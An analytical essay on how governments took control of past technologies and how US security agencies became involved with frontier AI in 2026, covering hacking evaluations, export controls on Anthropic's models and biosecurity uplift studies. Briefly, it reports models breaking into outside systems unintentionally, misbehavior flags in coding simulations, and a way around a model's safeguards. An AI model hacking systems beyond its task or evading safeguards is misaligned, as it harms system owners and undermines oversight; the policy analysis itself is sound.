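In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that he believed Germany was supporting uranium research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt unofficially, presented the letter on 11 October, and a new Uranium Committee of civilians and officers met ten days later. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Energy Department history, reports that little followed. The government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000, and through 1940 university scientists did most of the work, mainly with money from private foundations.

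The military's role in uranium research shrank at first. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved a new research committee under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator. Bush removed the military members of the Uranium Committee, kept foreign-born scientists off it, and stopped further publication on uranium. These security conditions were much like those at degree 3 on the five-degree scale, and a civilian imposed them two years before the Army took over.

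A British report changed American officials' minds about the atomic bomb. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 had offered no prospect of a bomb before 1945. In July, Bush received a draft report from a British group code-named the MAUD Committee. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. American officials trusted the scientists who made this estimate, and began to treat the bomb as an engineering plan rather than a distant possibility. They did so before any test and without any new action by an enemy.

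Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to speed up the research but to come back before starting production. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December brought the United States into the war. Nine days later, senior officials approved a new organization for the work. Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* treats this as a provisional go-ahead. Roosevelt did not approve full-scale construction until 28 December 1942. Gosling concludes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project."

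The Army became involved because the project had come to require large-scale construction. In May 1942 the scientists in charge couldn't tell which of four methods of making bomb material would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. That required land, factories and scarce materials, which the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to obtain. The need for secrecy was another reason to choose one of the armed services. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, 34 months after Sachs saw Roosevelt, 13 months after the British draft arrived, and eight months after Pearl Harbor.

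Private companies worked on the Manhattan Project as Army contractors. Managers at the chemical company DuPont doubted that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 and resisted the job, but they accepted it after General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, appealed to their patriotism. The government had no existing atomic industry to nationalize, whereas a government that wanted to repeat the project with AI would have to start by taking property from its owners.

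Fear of a German atomic bomb drove much of the Allied effort to build one, although German scientists were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. A government can therefore act on a mistaken belief about a rival's progress.

After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists lobbied against it, and Congress passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. A commission of five civilians took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. The act still imposed strict controls. It made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb, and it treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. The commission also continued to make bombs for the armed forces.

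### Radio

Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and President Wilson signed an order the same day that gave the Navy every American radio station it needed and allowed it to close the others. The Navy was in control by 7 April, according to Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. For the rest of the war, private citizens could not legally have even a working receiver, according to United States Early Radio History.

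The Navy could move so fast because it had been preparing since 1914. When war broke out in Europe, Wilson made the Navy responsible for keeping American radio stations neutral, and it placed censors in several of them. That September, a station owned by American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British firm, forwarded a British cruiser's request for supplies without showing it to the censor. The company denied that the Navy had the right to interfere. The Navy closed the station for almost four months, and a court dismissed the company's suit for lack of jurisdiction. Howeth writes that by July 1915 the Navy was also operating two commercial stations that exchanged messages with Germany.

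The State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) relies on a 1912 radio law that already allowed the president to close or take over stations in wartime, so Wilson didn't have to ask Congress for that power.

Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, had wanted a permanent takeover of commercial radio before the war began. In December 1916 he asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he drafted a week before the declaration of war and never sent, Daniels called radio "a natural Government monopoly." He argued that signals interfered with each other so badly that nobody could use radio well unless somebody controlled all of it. According to an editors' note to the letter, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations, slightly more than the 55 it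 had of its own. The war clearly triggered the takeover, since the bill was stuck in committee when it came, but the Navy Department had already planned the step.

Daniels used the war to buy many of the stations without Congress's consent. After the armistice, he asked to make the monopoly permanent, and a congressman accused him of forcing it on the government. Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses, and on 16 January 1919 the House committee unanimously shelved the bill. On 1 March 1920, nearly 16 months after the armistice, the Navy returned the stations that still had private owners.

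The Navy had lost degree 5, but it then got something close to degree 3 with a company's consent. In April 1919 Navy officers persuaded General Electric not to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to the British Marconi company, and suggested that it set up an American radio business instead. That business, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), was founded in October. According to Howeth, its articles of incorporation required every director and officer to be an American citizen, barred foreigners from holding or voting more than 20% of the stock, and let the government take part in the company's affairs if the directors agreed. President Wilson approved an admiral to represent the government at board meetings. Howeth, a retired naval captain, tells the story from the Navy's side and guesses at some of what Wilson knew, but the terms themselves are clear.

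### Space

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The launch is the clearest case here of a rival's success, and its most visible result was the creation of a civilian agency. The space historian Ted Spitzmiller says in *50 Years Ago* that the Navy, the Air Force and the Army each had a space program before Sputnik.

Congress began hearings in November 1957, the month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to History of Information's *NASA is Founded*, Congress was alarmed and wanted immediate action, while President Eisenhower and his advisers preferred to go more slowly. The government first created a military agency. In February 1958, four months after the launch, it set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Defense Department to develop space technology for military use. According to a chronology from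 the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian agency on 2 April and signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October, almost exactly a year after the launch.

The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* declares that space activities should serve peaceful purposes and puts a civilian agency, NASA, in charge of them, except for work "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defense. That work goes to the Defense Department, and the president decides what belongs in each category. The exception was large. In the month ARPA began, Eisenhower approved a secret spy satellite called Corona, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force ran while NASA prepared to send up astronauts in public.

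The United States chose a civilian space agency partly because most of the agency already existed. NASA absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body that dated from 1915, as the Eisenhower Library notes. NASA could therefore open nine weeks after the law passed, with working laboratories and experienced staff. A civilian program probably also suited a contest over prestige, because the United States wanted the world to watch its launches, and military secrecy would have made that difficult.

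### Cryptography

In cryptography, the trigger was a scientific paper rather than a war, an attack or a rival pulling ahead. Until the 1970s the NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the world's advanced work on codes. In November 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Banks, and later internet companies, needed such methods, but the NSA had reason to worry about them because its job is to read foreign messages.

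The first warning came in July 1977, eight months after the paper appeared, when an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society that had published it. He said that weapons export rules also covered cryptography, so authors and conference organizers might be breaking the law. The agency said he had written on his own account. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, which meant he could be prosecuted for discussing his own invention. Officials lifted the order within a few months, after the university protested.

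Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, turned to negotiation. In 1981, a study group of NSA representatives and academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. This arrangement was close to degree 2, because the NSA could judge papers but couldn't enforce its decisions.

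The export rules were stricter and lasted longer. The State Department licensed strong encryption as if it were a weapon, with the NSA's advice, so an American company could sell a product freely in Ohio but not in France. That is a degree 3 condition on release. Four episodes wore it down:

- In 1991 a programmer named Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges.
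- In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave spare keys with the government. Hardly anyone bought it.
- In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls.
- In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing.

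In January 2000, a little over 23 years after the Stanford paper, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption once it had passed a single technical review. The security agencies lost partly because a good encryption method fits in a few printed pages, and partly because a growing software industry wanted to sell abroad. Model weights are easier to guard, since a company can sell access to a model over the internet without publishing the weights, but the commercial pressure to export is much the same.

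### Biology

Biology went through three separate scares, and civilians kept charge after each one.

Scientists themselves raised the first alarm about joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues in a letter to suspend certain experiments of this kind, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a civilian agency that funds medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. The guidelines were binding for NIH grant holders, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

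Participants at Asilomar worried about accidents, and the organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969 and in 1972 had signed the treaty banning them. The armed forces therefore could not openly claim recombinant DNA techniques the way they had claimed radio and atomic energy.

In the fall of 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people and sickened 17 others. Three weeks after the first death, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain groups, including people with serious criminal records, from possessing the most dangerous germs and toxins. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register and their staff to pass a background check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). These are the kinds of conditions that define degree 3, but the health and agriculture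 departments administer them. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biological defense laboratory, so military custody would have been a poor remedy.

The third dispute was about publication. In 2011 laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, with NIH money, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government did not try to classify the research, though a 1985 presidential directive names classification as the proper way to restrict federally funded basic science. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government did require the Rotterdam team to obtain an export license before publishing, and it granted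 the license.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Time to the response | Furthest control by security agencies | Who ended up in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Einstein's letter, then the British report and Pearl Harbor | 10 days to a committee, 34 months to Army control | Degree 5 | A civilian commission, from 1947 |
| Radio | Declaration of war, April 1917 | 1 day | Degree 5 | Private companies, with limits on foreign ownership at RCA |
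| Space | Sputnik, October 1957 | 4 months to ARPA, 12 months to the opening of NASA | Degree 5 for military programs only | NASA for civilian work, the Defense Department and CIA for the rest |
| Cryptography | Stanford paper, November 1976 | 8 months to a warning, over 4 years to voluntary review | Degree 3, through export rules | Private companies and researchers, under the Commerce Department's rules |
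| Biology, 1974 | Scientists' own warning | 23 months to NIH guidelines | None | NIH |
| Biology, 2001 | Anthrax letters | 3 weeks to a first law, 8 months to a second | Close to degree 3, mostly under civilian departments | Health and agriculture departments, with FBI checks |
| Biology, 2011 | Altered bird flu | About 3 months to the board's request | None | Journals and NIH |

### War, a rival's success or a scare at home?

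War was the best predictor of military control in these cases. The armed forces took over privately run radio and civilian atomic research during wartime and handed both back about 16 months after the fighting stopped. No peacetime shock in the table led to a military takeover.

War alone was not enough to bring military control, though. Congress relied on civilian departments when it responded to the anthrax letters, even though American forces were already fighting in Afghanistan. The technology's military usefulness seems to have mattered as much as the war. The Navy needed radio to command its ships, and the Army thought the bomb could decide the outcome of the war, but stricter laboratory rules would not have helped American forces in battle.

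A rival's success, real or imagined, made the government more willing to spend. Sputnik led to two new agencies within a year, one of them military, but it did not bring any private business under the armed forces. Before Pearl Harbor, fear of Germany similarly led to committees and modest grants for atomic research. The Army took command only after the United States entered the war, although the British report had made the case for a bomb months earlier. The Army might have taken command even if the country had stayed out, since Roosevelt had agreed in October 1941 that Bush could consult it about construction.

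Scares at home led to rules on laboratories, publications and staff. The anthrax letters of 2001 produced the quickest new law in the table, because people had died and Congress was already writing a security bill. The response to Berg's 1974 letter was among the slowest, because nobody had been hurt.

The state of the government's preparations explains the speed of the response better than the size of the shock does. Wilson needed a day because he had the legal power, a department that wanted the job, and naval staff who knew how to run a radio station. Eisenhower could draw on experienced staff at NASA's predecessor, but he had to wait for Congress to pass a law setting up a civilian space agency. The Defense Production Act might give a president some of the power over AI that the 1912 law gave Wilson over radio.

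### Why some shocks produced civilian agencies

Leung describes three things a government wants from such a technology: economic growth, military strength, and protection from the risks it creates. Her list helps explain the results, though the argument that follows is not hers. Officials who mainly wanted a military tool gave the work to the armed forces. When they mainly wanted to keep a technology from foreigners, they used secrecy orders and export licenses, but they relaxed these controls on cryptography as the economic cost rose. When they worried about laboratory accidents, they relied on the agency that funded the laboratories.

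Control also depended on which agencies already had the expertise and equipment. NIH had the biologists and NASA's predecessor had the wind tunnels, so civilian control was quick and inexpensive to set up. The government's cryptography experts worked for the NSA, so university researchers ended up negotiating with an intelligence agency over their own papers. AI looks more like cryptography in this respect. CAISI, the civilian testing center, is small and short of money, while the NSA has the people who can judge whether a model is good at hacking.

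Politics also helped decide who controlled the atomic bomb and radio. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned to take it away from the Army, and a midterm election ended the Navy's hopes of a radio monopoly. In both cases Congress acted in peacetime, when the armed forces could no longer argue that lives depended on its decision. AI companies and their staff may have less influence than the atomic scientists did. Leung predicted in 2019 that AI researchers would lose political power over time, even though employee protests made them look strong at the time.

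### What five cases cannot show

These cases are famous because people fought over who should control the technology, so the list leaves out technologies that alarmed officials for a while but stayed in private hands without a fight. Leung considered lasers, microprocessors and nanotechnology but set them aside because they scored lower on her criteria. Without such cases, nobody can say how often a shock leads to control. The finding about war rests on two examples, so a third could overturn it.

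The response times also depend on which event is treated as the trigger. The Army gained control of the bomb project 34 months after Einstein's letter, 13 months after the British report and eight months after Pearl Harbor. People can therefore use the same case to argue that governments are slow or that a takeover would be sudden.

Leung's thesis is more careful than most uses of history in this debate, but she developed her model partly from intuition and refined it as she studied her cases, so those cases don't independently test it. Her forecasts are better evidence because she made them in advance. She expected the government to increasingly restrict AI companies on national security grounds, especially through export controls, and the limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 were a measure of that kind.

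All five cases are American, and in most of them the government was already the main funder or customer. Leung points out that global companies with their own money now lead the development of important technologies. Radio is the only case in which the armed forces seized a working private industry. That industry consisted of a few dozen coastal stations, and a company under foreign control owned the largest group of them.

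## Has AI hacking ability already brought security agencies in?

AI hacking ability has already given the NSA a role in assessing frontier models. This happened in peacetime, about two months after Anthropic previewed a model that alarmed officials. The agency gained early access to models and a classified test, but no power to stop a release. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models, but it did so through the Commerce Department, using export controls rather than the new assessment scheme.

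### Why security agencies react early to hacking

A model that finds software flaws helps the NSA spy on foreign networks and protect American ones. If the agency gets such a model a month before anyone else, it can repair military systems or break into a rival's. Officials therefore have reason to want the ability for themselves and to keep it from others.

Some evidence suggests that security agencies want frontier AI. Around the start of May 2026, the Pentagon said seven AI companies had agreed to put their models on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. US Policy Pulse's *AI Regulation and National Security*, a news digest, mentions reports that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos for cyber operations, though a digest is weak evidence about secret work.

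Officials also fear that the ability will spread. Banks, hospitals and armies run many of the same programs, so one flaw can expose all of them. The maker of a program can write a fix, but it protects an organization only once it is installed, which may take months. If the fixes are not yet installed when attackers get a model that finds thousands of flaws, the attackers have a large advantage, so even a few weeks' head start is valuable to defenders.

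Hacking is also easier to test than most dangerous abilities. Evaluators can build a copy of a company's network on their own machines, tell a model to take it over, and record how far it gets. The test harms nobody and the result is hard to dispute, so officials can write a threshold into a rule.

### How well can the models hack?

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

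With only ten attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a later model that succeeds in five of ten isn't clearly better. The more important finding is that a model can complete the whole attack at all.

This ability can seem to arrive suddenly because a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. Suppose an attempt takes 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 96% it will finish about 27%, and at 99% about 72%. Real models can retry a step, so these figures are only an illustration.

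An attacker may also need only one success. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. In a real network, however, defenders might notice the first failure and block the next four attempts.

In late June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, whose biggest gains were in finding and exploiting software flaws. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol seemed to lag only slightly behind Mythos 5, Anthropic's improved Mythos model. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one.

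That result kept Sol below "Critical," the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person guiding each step, or if it can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target given only a goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. At the start of September it made Astra the first model designated Critical.

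OpenAI wrote this definition, ran the tests and announced the result, so "Critical" is the company's own label. The government's label, under the June order, is "covered frontier model." A model could meet one threshold but not the other, and outsiders can't compare the two because the government's is secret.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, starting on 3 September. It limited the full hacking ability to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also argues that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That is reassuring about what the model does unprompted, but it is weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could get it to do.

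### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

The Trump administration initially opposed this kind of oversight. On its first day it withdrew a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's testing center in June 2025, he criticized regulation "used under the guise of national security," according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A year later his department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models.

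Mythos Preview seems to have changed the administration's position. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defenses before others had anything similar. By 4 May, news outlets were reporting that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models before release, and that Mythos had prompted this.

The next day the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements, so all five labs the department counted as leading now let the government test models before release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions whose safeguards the developer had removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies, ExecutiveGov reports. Security agencies can therefore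 take part in testing that a civilian office runs.

Mythos may not have triggered these agreements. According to Reuters, they carried out a promise the administration made in July 2025. The June order is a stronger case because it focuses on hacking, and it also reversed the administration's earlier policy.

Accounts of the draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, also calls the signed order a scaled-back version. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, finds the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. It would be odd to call the two nearly identical if testing had changed from mandatory to voluntary.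 Mandatory review was probably discussed at an earlier stage, and the last round of lobbying cut a voluntary window from 90 days to 30.

### What does the order of 2 June do?

The White House text puts the NSA, the Treasury and CISA (the civilian cyber-defense agency) in charge of the classified test and the voluntary framework. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish both.

The NSA has the most important power, but the order's wording is ambiguous. Under the order, the three offices determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, but "such a determination" is left to the NSA's director. That could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both. It objects that one agency then sets the standard and applies it, with no outside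 expert to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's work.

The Treasury's job is defensive. The order gave it 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and prioritize repairs. CISA is to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order thus gives defenders some of the AI hacking ability that it is meant to keep from attackers.

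Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who get it after the government. The text gives the government 30 days of access before release to these partners, not before public release as many news reports say, so the public might wait longer. The order also calls for limits on how the government uses the model but does not specify them, which leaves open whether the NSA could use a model in its own operations during those 30 days.

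The order's bar on licensing applies only to section 3(c), which officials may not use to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Another clause leaves each department's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### Why did Anthropic switch off Fable 5?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government directive. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic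 cut off access for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, which fits the reported warning from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision and called it a misunderstanding. It argued that people could already get similar results from other public models, according to Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*.

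Hacking was probably the main concern, though the known parts of the letter do not confirm it. Officials had worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's models since April. When they began to relax the ban in late June, they first gave a small group of American cybersecurity firms access to Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively finding and addressing security risks. He wrote publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. "Alignment" usually refers to whether an AI system does what its developers intend, but Lutnick seems to have meant something broader.

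Earlier export controls on AI had mostly covered chips and computing equipment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. For 18 days, the government decided who could use two of the world's most capable models and which Anthropic employees could work with them.

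### The delay at OpenAI

On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the administration's request, not under an order. The company submitted names, the government gave feedback, and only approved customers got access. The general launch followed on 9 July.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but Altman told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company said it had agreed because this was the best way to get a wider release within weeks.

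Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, says the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a company that needs government approval for each customer is in much the same position as one that needs a license. A formal system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal.

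A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on Sol's release since before Anthropic switched off its models, so it would be too simple to say that the order against Anthropic frightened OpenAI into agreeing.

### What became of the voluntary framework?

The administration presented the framework to companies on 4 August. The text is unpublished, so accounts of it come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Several of them say the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk."

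This definition is broader than the order's because a "national security risk" could include biological weapons or military uses, while the order's test measures only hacking. It is also narrower because it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework says that nothing in it restricts these models after release, so if a developer published the weights of a model that hacks as well as Mythos, the framework would not slow its spread.

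During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. Axios does not specify whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. If they are the developer's, the limit is a security condition on staff, which would be degree 3. They are more likely the government's, because the order calls for safeguards against leaks and insiders when the government receives a model, and in that case the rules mainly protect the company.

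Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. This saves officials from testing a model that will change, but the review does not cover models still in training. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review, which may reduce the NSA's influence even though the order gives its director the decision on the threshold.

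It is harder to find out who has joined. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but attending did not commit them to taking part. More than a week later, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) noted that the administration had not said which models would be covered or when testing would begin.

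OpenAI is the clearest known participant. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra before its release. He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it." He did not describe the result or name the agencies that ran the tests.

The government supplemented the framework with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September. Several companies had already disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The signatories promised internal controls, a separate team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. One aim is to keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None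 of these four measures puts a security agency in charge.

### The December statement on cryptography

In late 2026 AI companies told the government about discoveries that affect the codes protecting much of the internet. Anthropic published one of them on 30 November. An unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography. This family of codes is designed to resist quantum computers, which are still in development but could one day break many older codes.

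Two of the main new standards depend on this mathematics. Anthropic said the method does not break them in practice, but that the company was now somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Outside experts were less worried. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves.

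On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, but they urged government and industry to upgrade faster. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement does not name the systems affected. The same day, the NSA separately told operators of national security systems that AI and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat."

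The two messages don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they can break the code. A code that is safe today may therefore be a poor choice for information that must stay secret for 20 years. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam makes this argument in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*.

The joint statement is evidence of cooperation more than control. It put no conditions on the AI companies, and the NSA's advice applied to operators of government systems. Anthropic published its result two days before the agencies commented. In 1977, by contrast, an NSA employee responded to new academic research on cryptography by warning about export law.

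A more serious discovery, such as a way to break a widely used code, might bring a different response. The NSA would have good reason to keep the method secret, because it could use it to read foreign messages and would want to keep others from doing the same. It might then try to restrict the model too. The public may have seen only part of what the companies disclosed. The NSA refers to discoveries affecting some systems already in use, while ITPro notes that Anthropic's announcement dealt with the newer codes meant to replace them.

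### Is a voluntary scheme control?

The table applies the five-degree scale to the measures of 2026.

| Measure | Who acted | Degree | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Commerce Department, with evaluators from other agencies | Partly 2 | Yes |
| Executive order and framework, June to August | NSA, Treasury and CISA | 1 and 2 | Yes, on paper |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Commerce Department | Conditions like those of 3, under a civilian office | No |
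| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June to 9 July | The administration, by request | Close to 3 in effect | Yes, but at an unknown cost |
| Review of GPT-6 Astra, by early September | The administration, agencies not named | 1, and probably 2 | Yes, though Altman treated it as a matter of course |
| Cryptography statement, December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None over AI companies | Not applicable |

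Critics object that a scheme companies can ignore isn't control. The June order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out, and some supporters of government testing consider it too weak. Roll Call (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley responded to the order by calling for his own bill, which would make reviews mandatory and put the Energy Department in charge of them.

The objection is right about the text of the order, which would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra without a review. The security agencies can now see and test models, but only if the companies let them.

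But a lab that refused a voluntary review would be taking a risk with its next launch. Since 12 June, every American lab has known that the Commerce Department can cut off a model's foreign users the same day, without a detailed explanation. In the case of Sol, OpenAI accepted restrictions it openly disliked, which suggests that such requests are hard to refuse.

Companies also have their own reasons to take part. They can learn how their models perform on a classified test, improve their chances of government contracts, and share some of the blame if something goes wrong. We know of no case in which a leading lab refused and released its model anyway, so we can't separate these motives from fear.

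Astra is the best evidence that control remains limited. OpenAI rated it more dangerous than Sol, but the government delayed Sol and apparently let Astra go ahead after a review. OpenAI decided which customers would get the full hacking ability. The administration may have been satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards or trusted a process that did not exist in June.

Forecasters who named hacking as a trigger correctly expected it to draw in security agencies. Aschenbrenner expected demonstrations of AI hacking ability to help push the country towards a government project, but so far they have not. *AI 2027*, in which hacking ability leads only to new contract terms, was closer to what happened. The actual response came about eight months earlier than the one in the scenario, and its binding part lasted 18 days.

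## Would help with biological or chemical weapons get a model classified?

No published account describes a government classifying or taking over an AI model because it could help with biological or chemical weapons. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have treated several of their models as possibly able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon of either kind. Conflicting evidence partly explains why governments have not classified these models. Models outscore virologists on written tests, but they made little measurable difference to how well beginners did in a laboratory.

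### Why do the tests disagree?

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have a model with similar people who have only other tools, such as a search engine. If 10 in 100 succeed without the model and 15 in 100 succeed with it, the model has multiplied their chances by 1.5. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so every study uses a substitute task, and the measured uplift depends heavily on which task they choose.

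The cheapest substitute is a written test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Novices who used AI scored only 28%. They apparently failed to make use of much of the models' ability, perhaps because beginners don't know what to ask or which answers to trust.

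Novices gain more on work they can do entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of such tasks than novices with only the internet. AI agents can also do some of this work without a person. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found that every agent they tested beat the median expert on three tasks that combine biology and software. None of the tasks in either study involves hands-on lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

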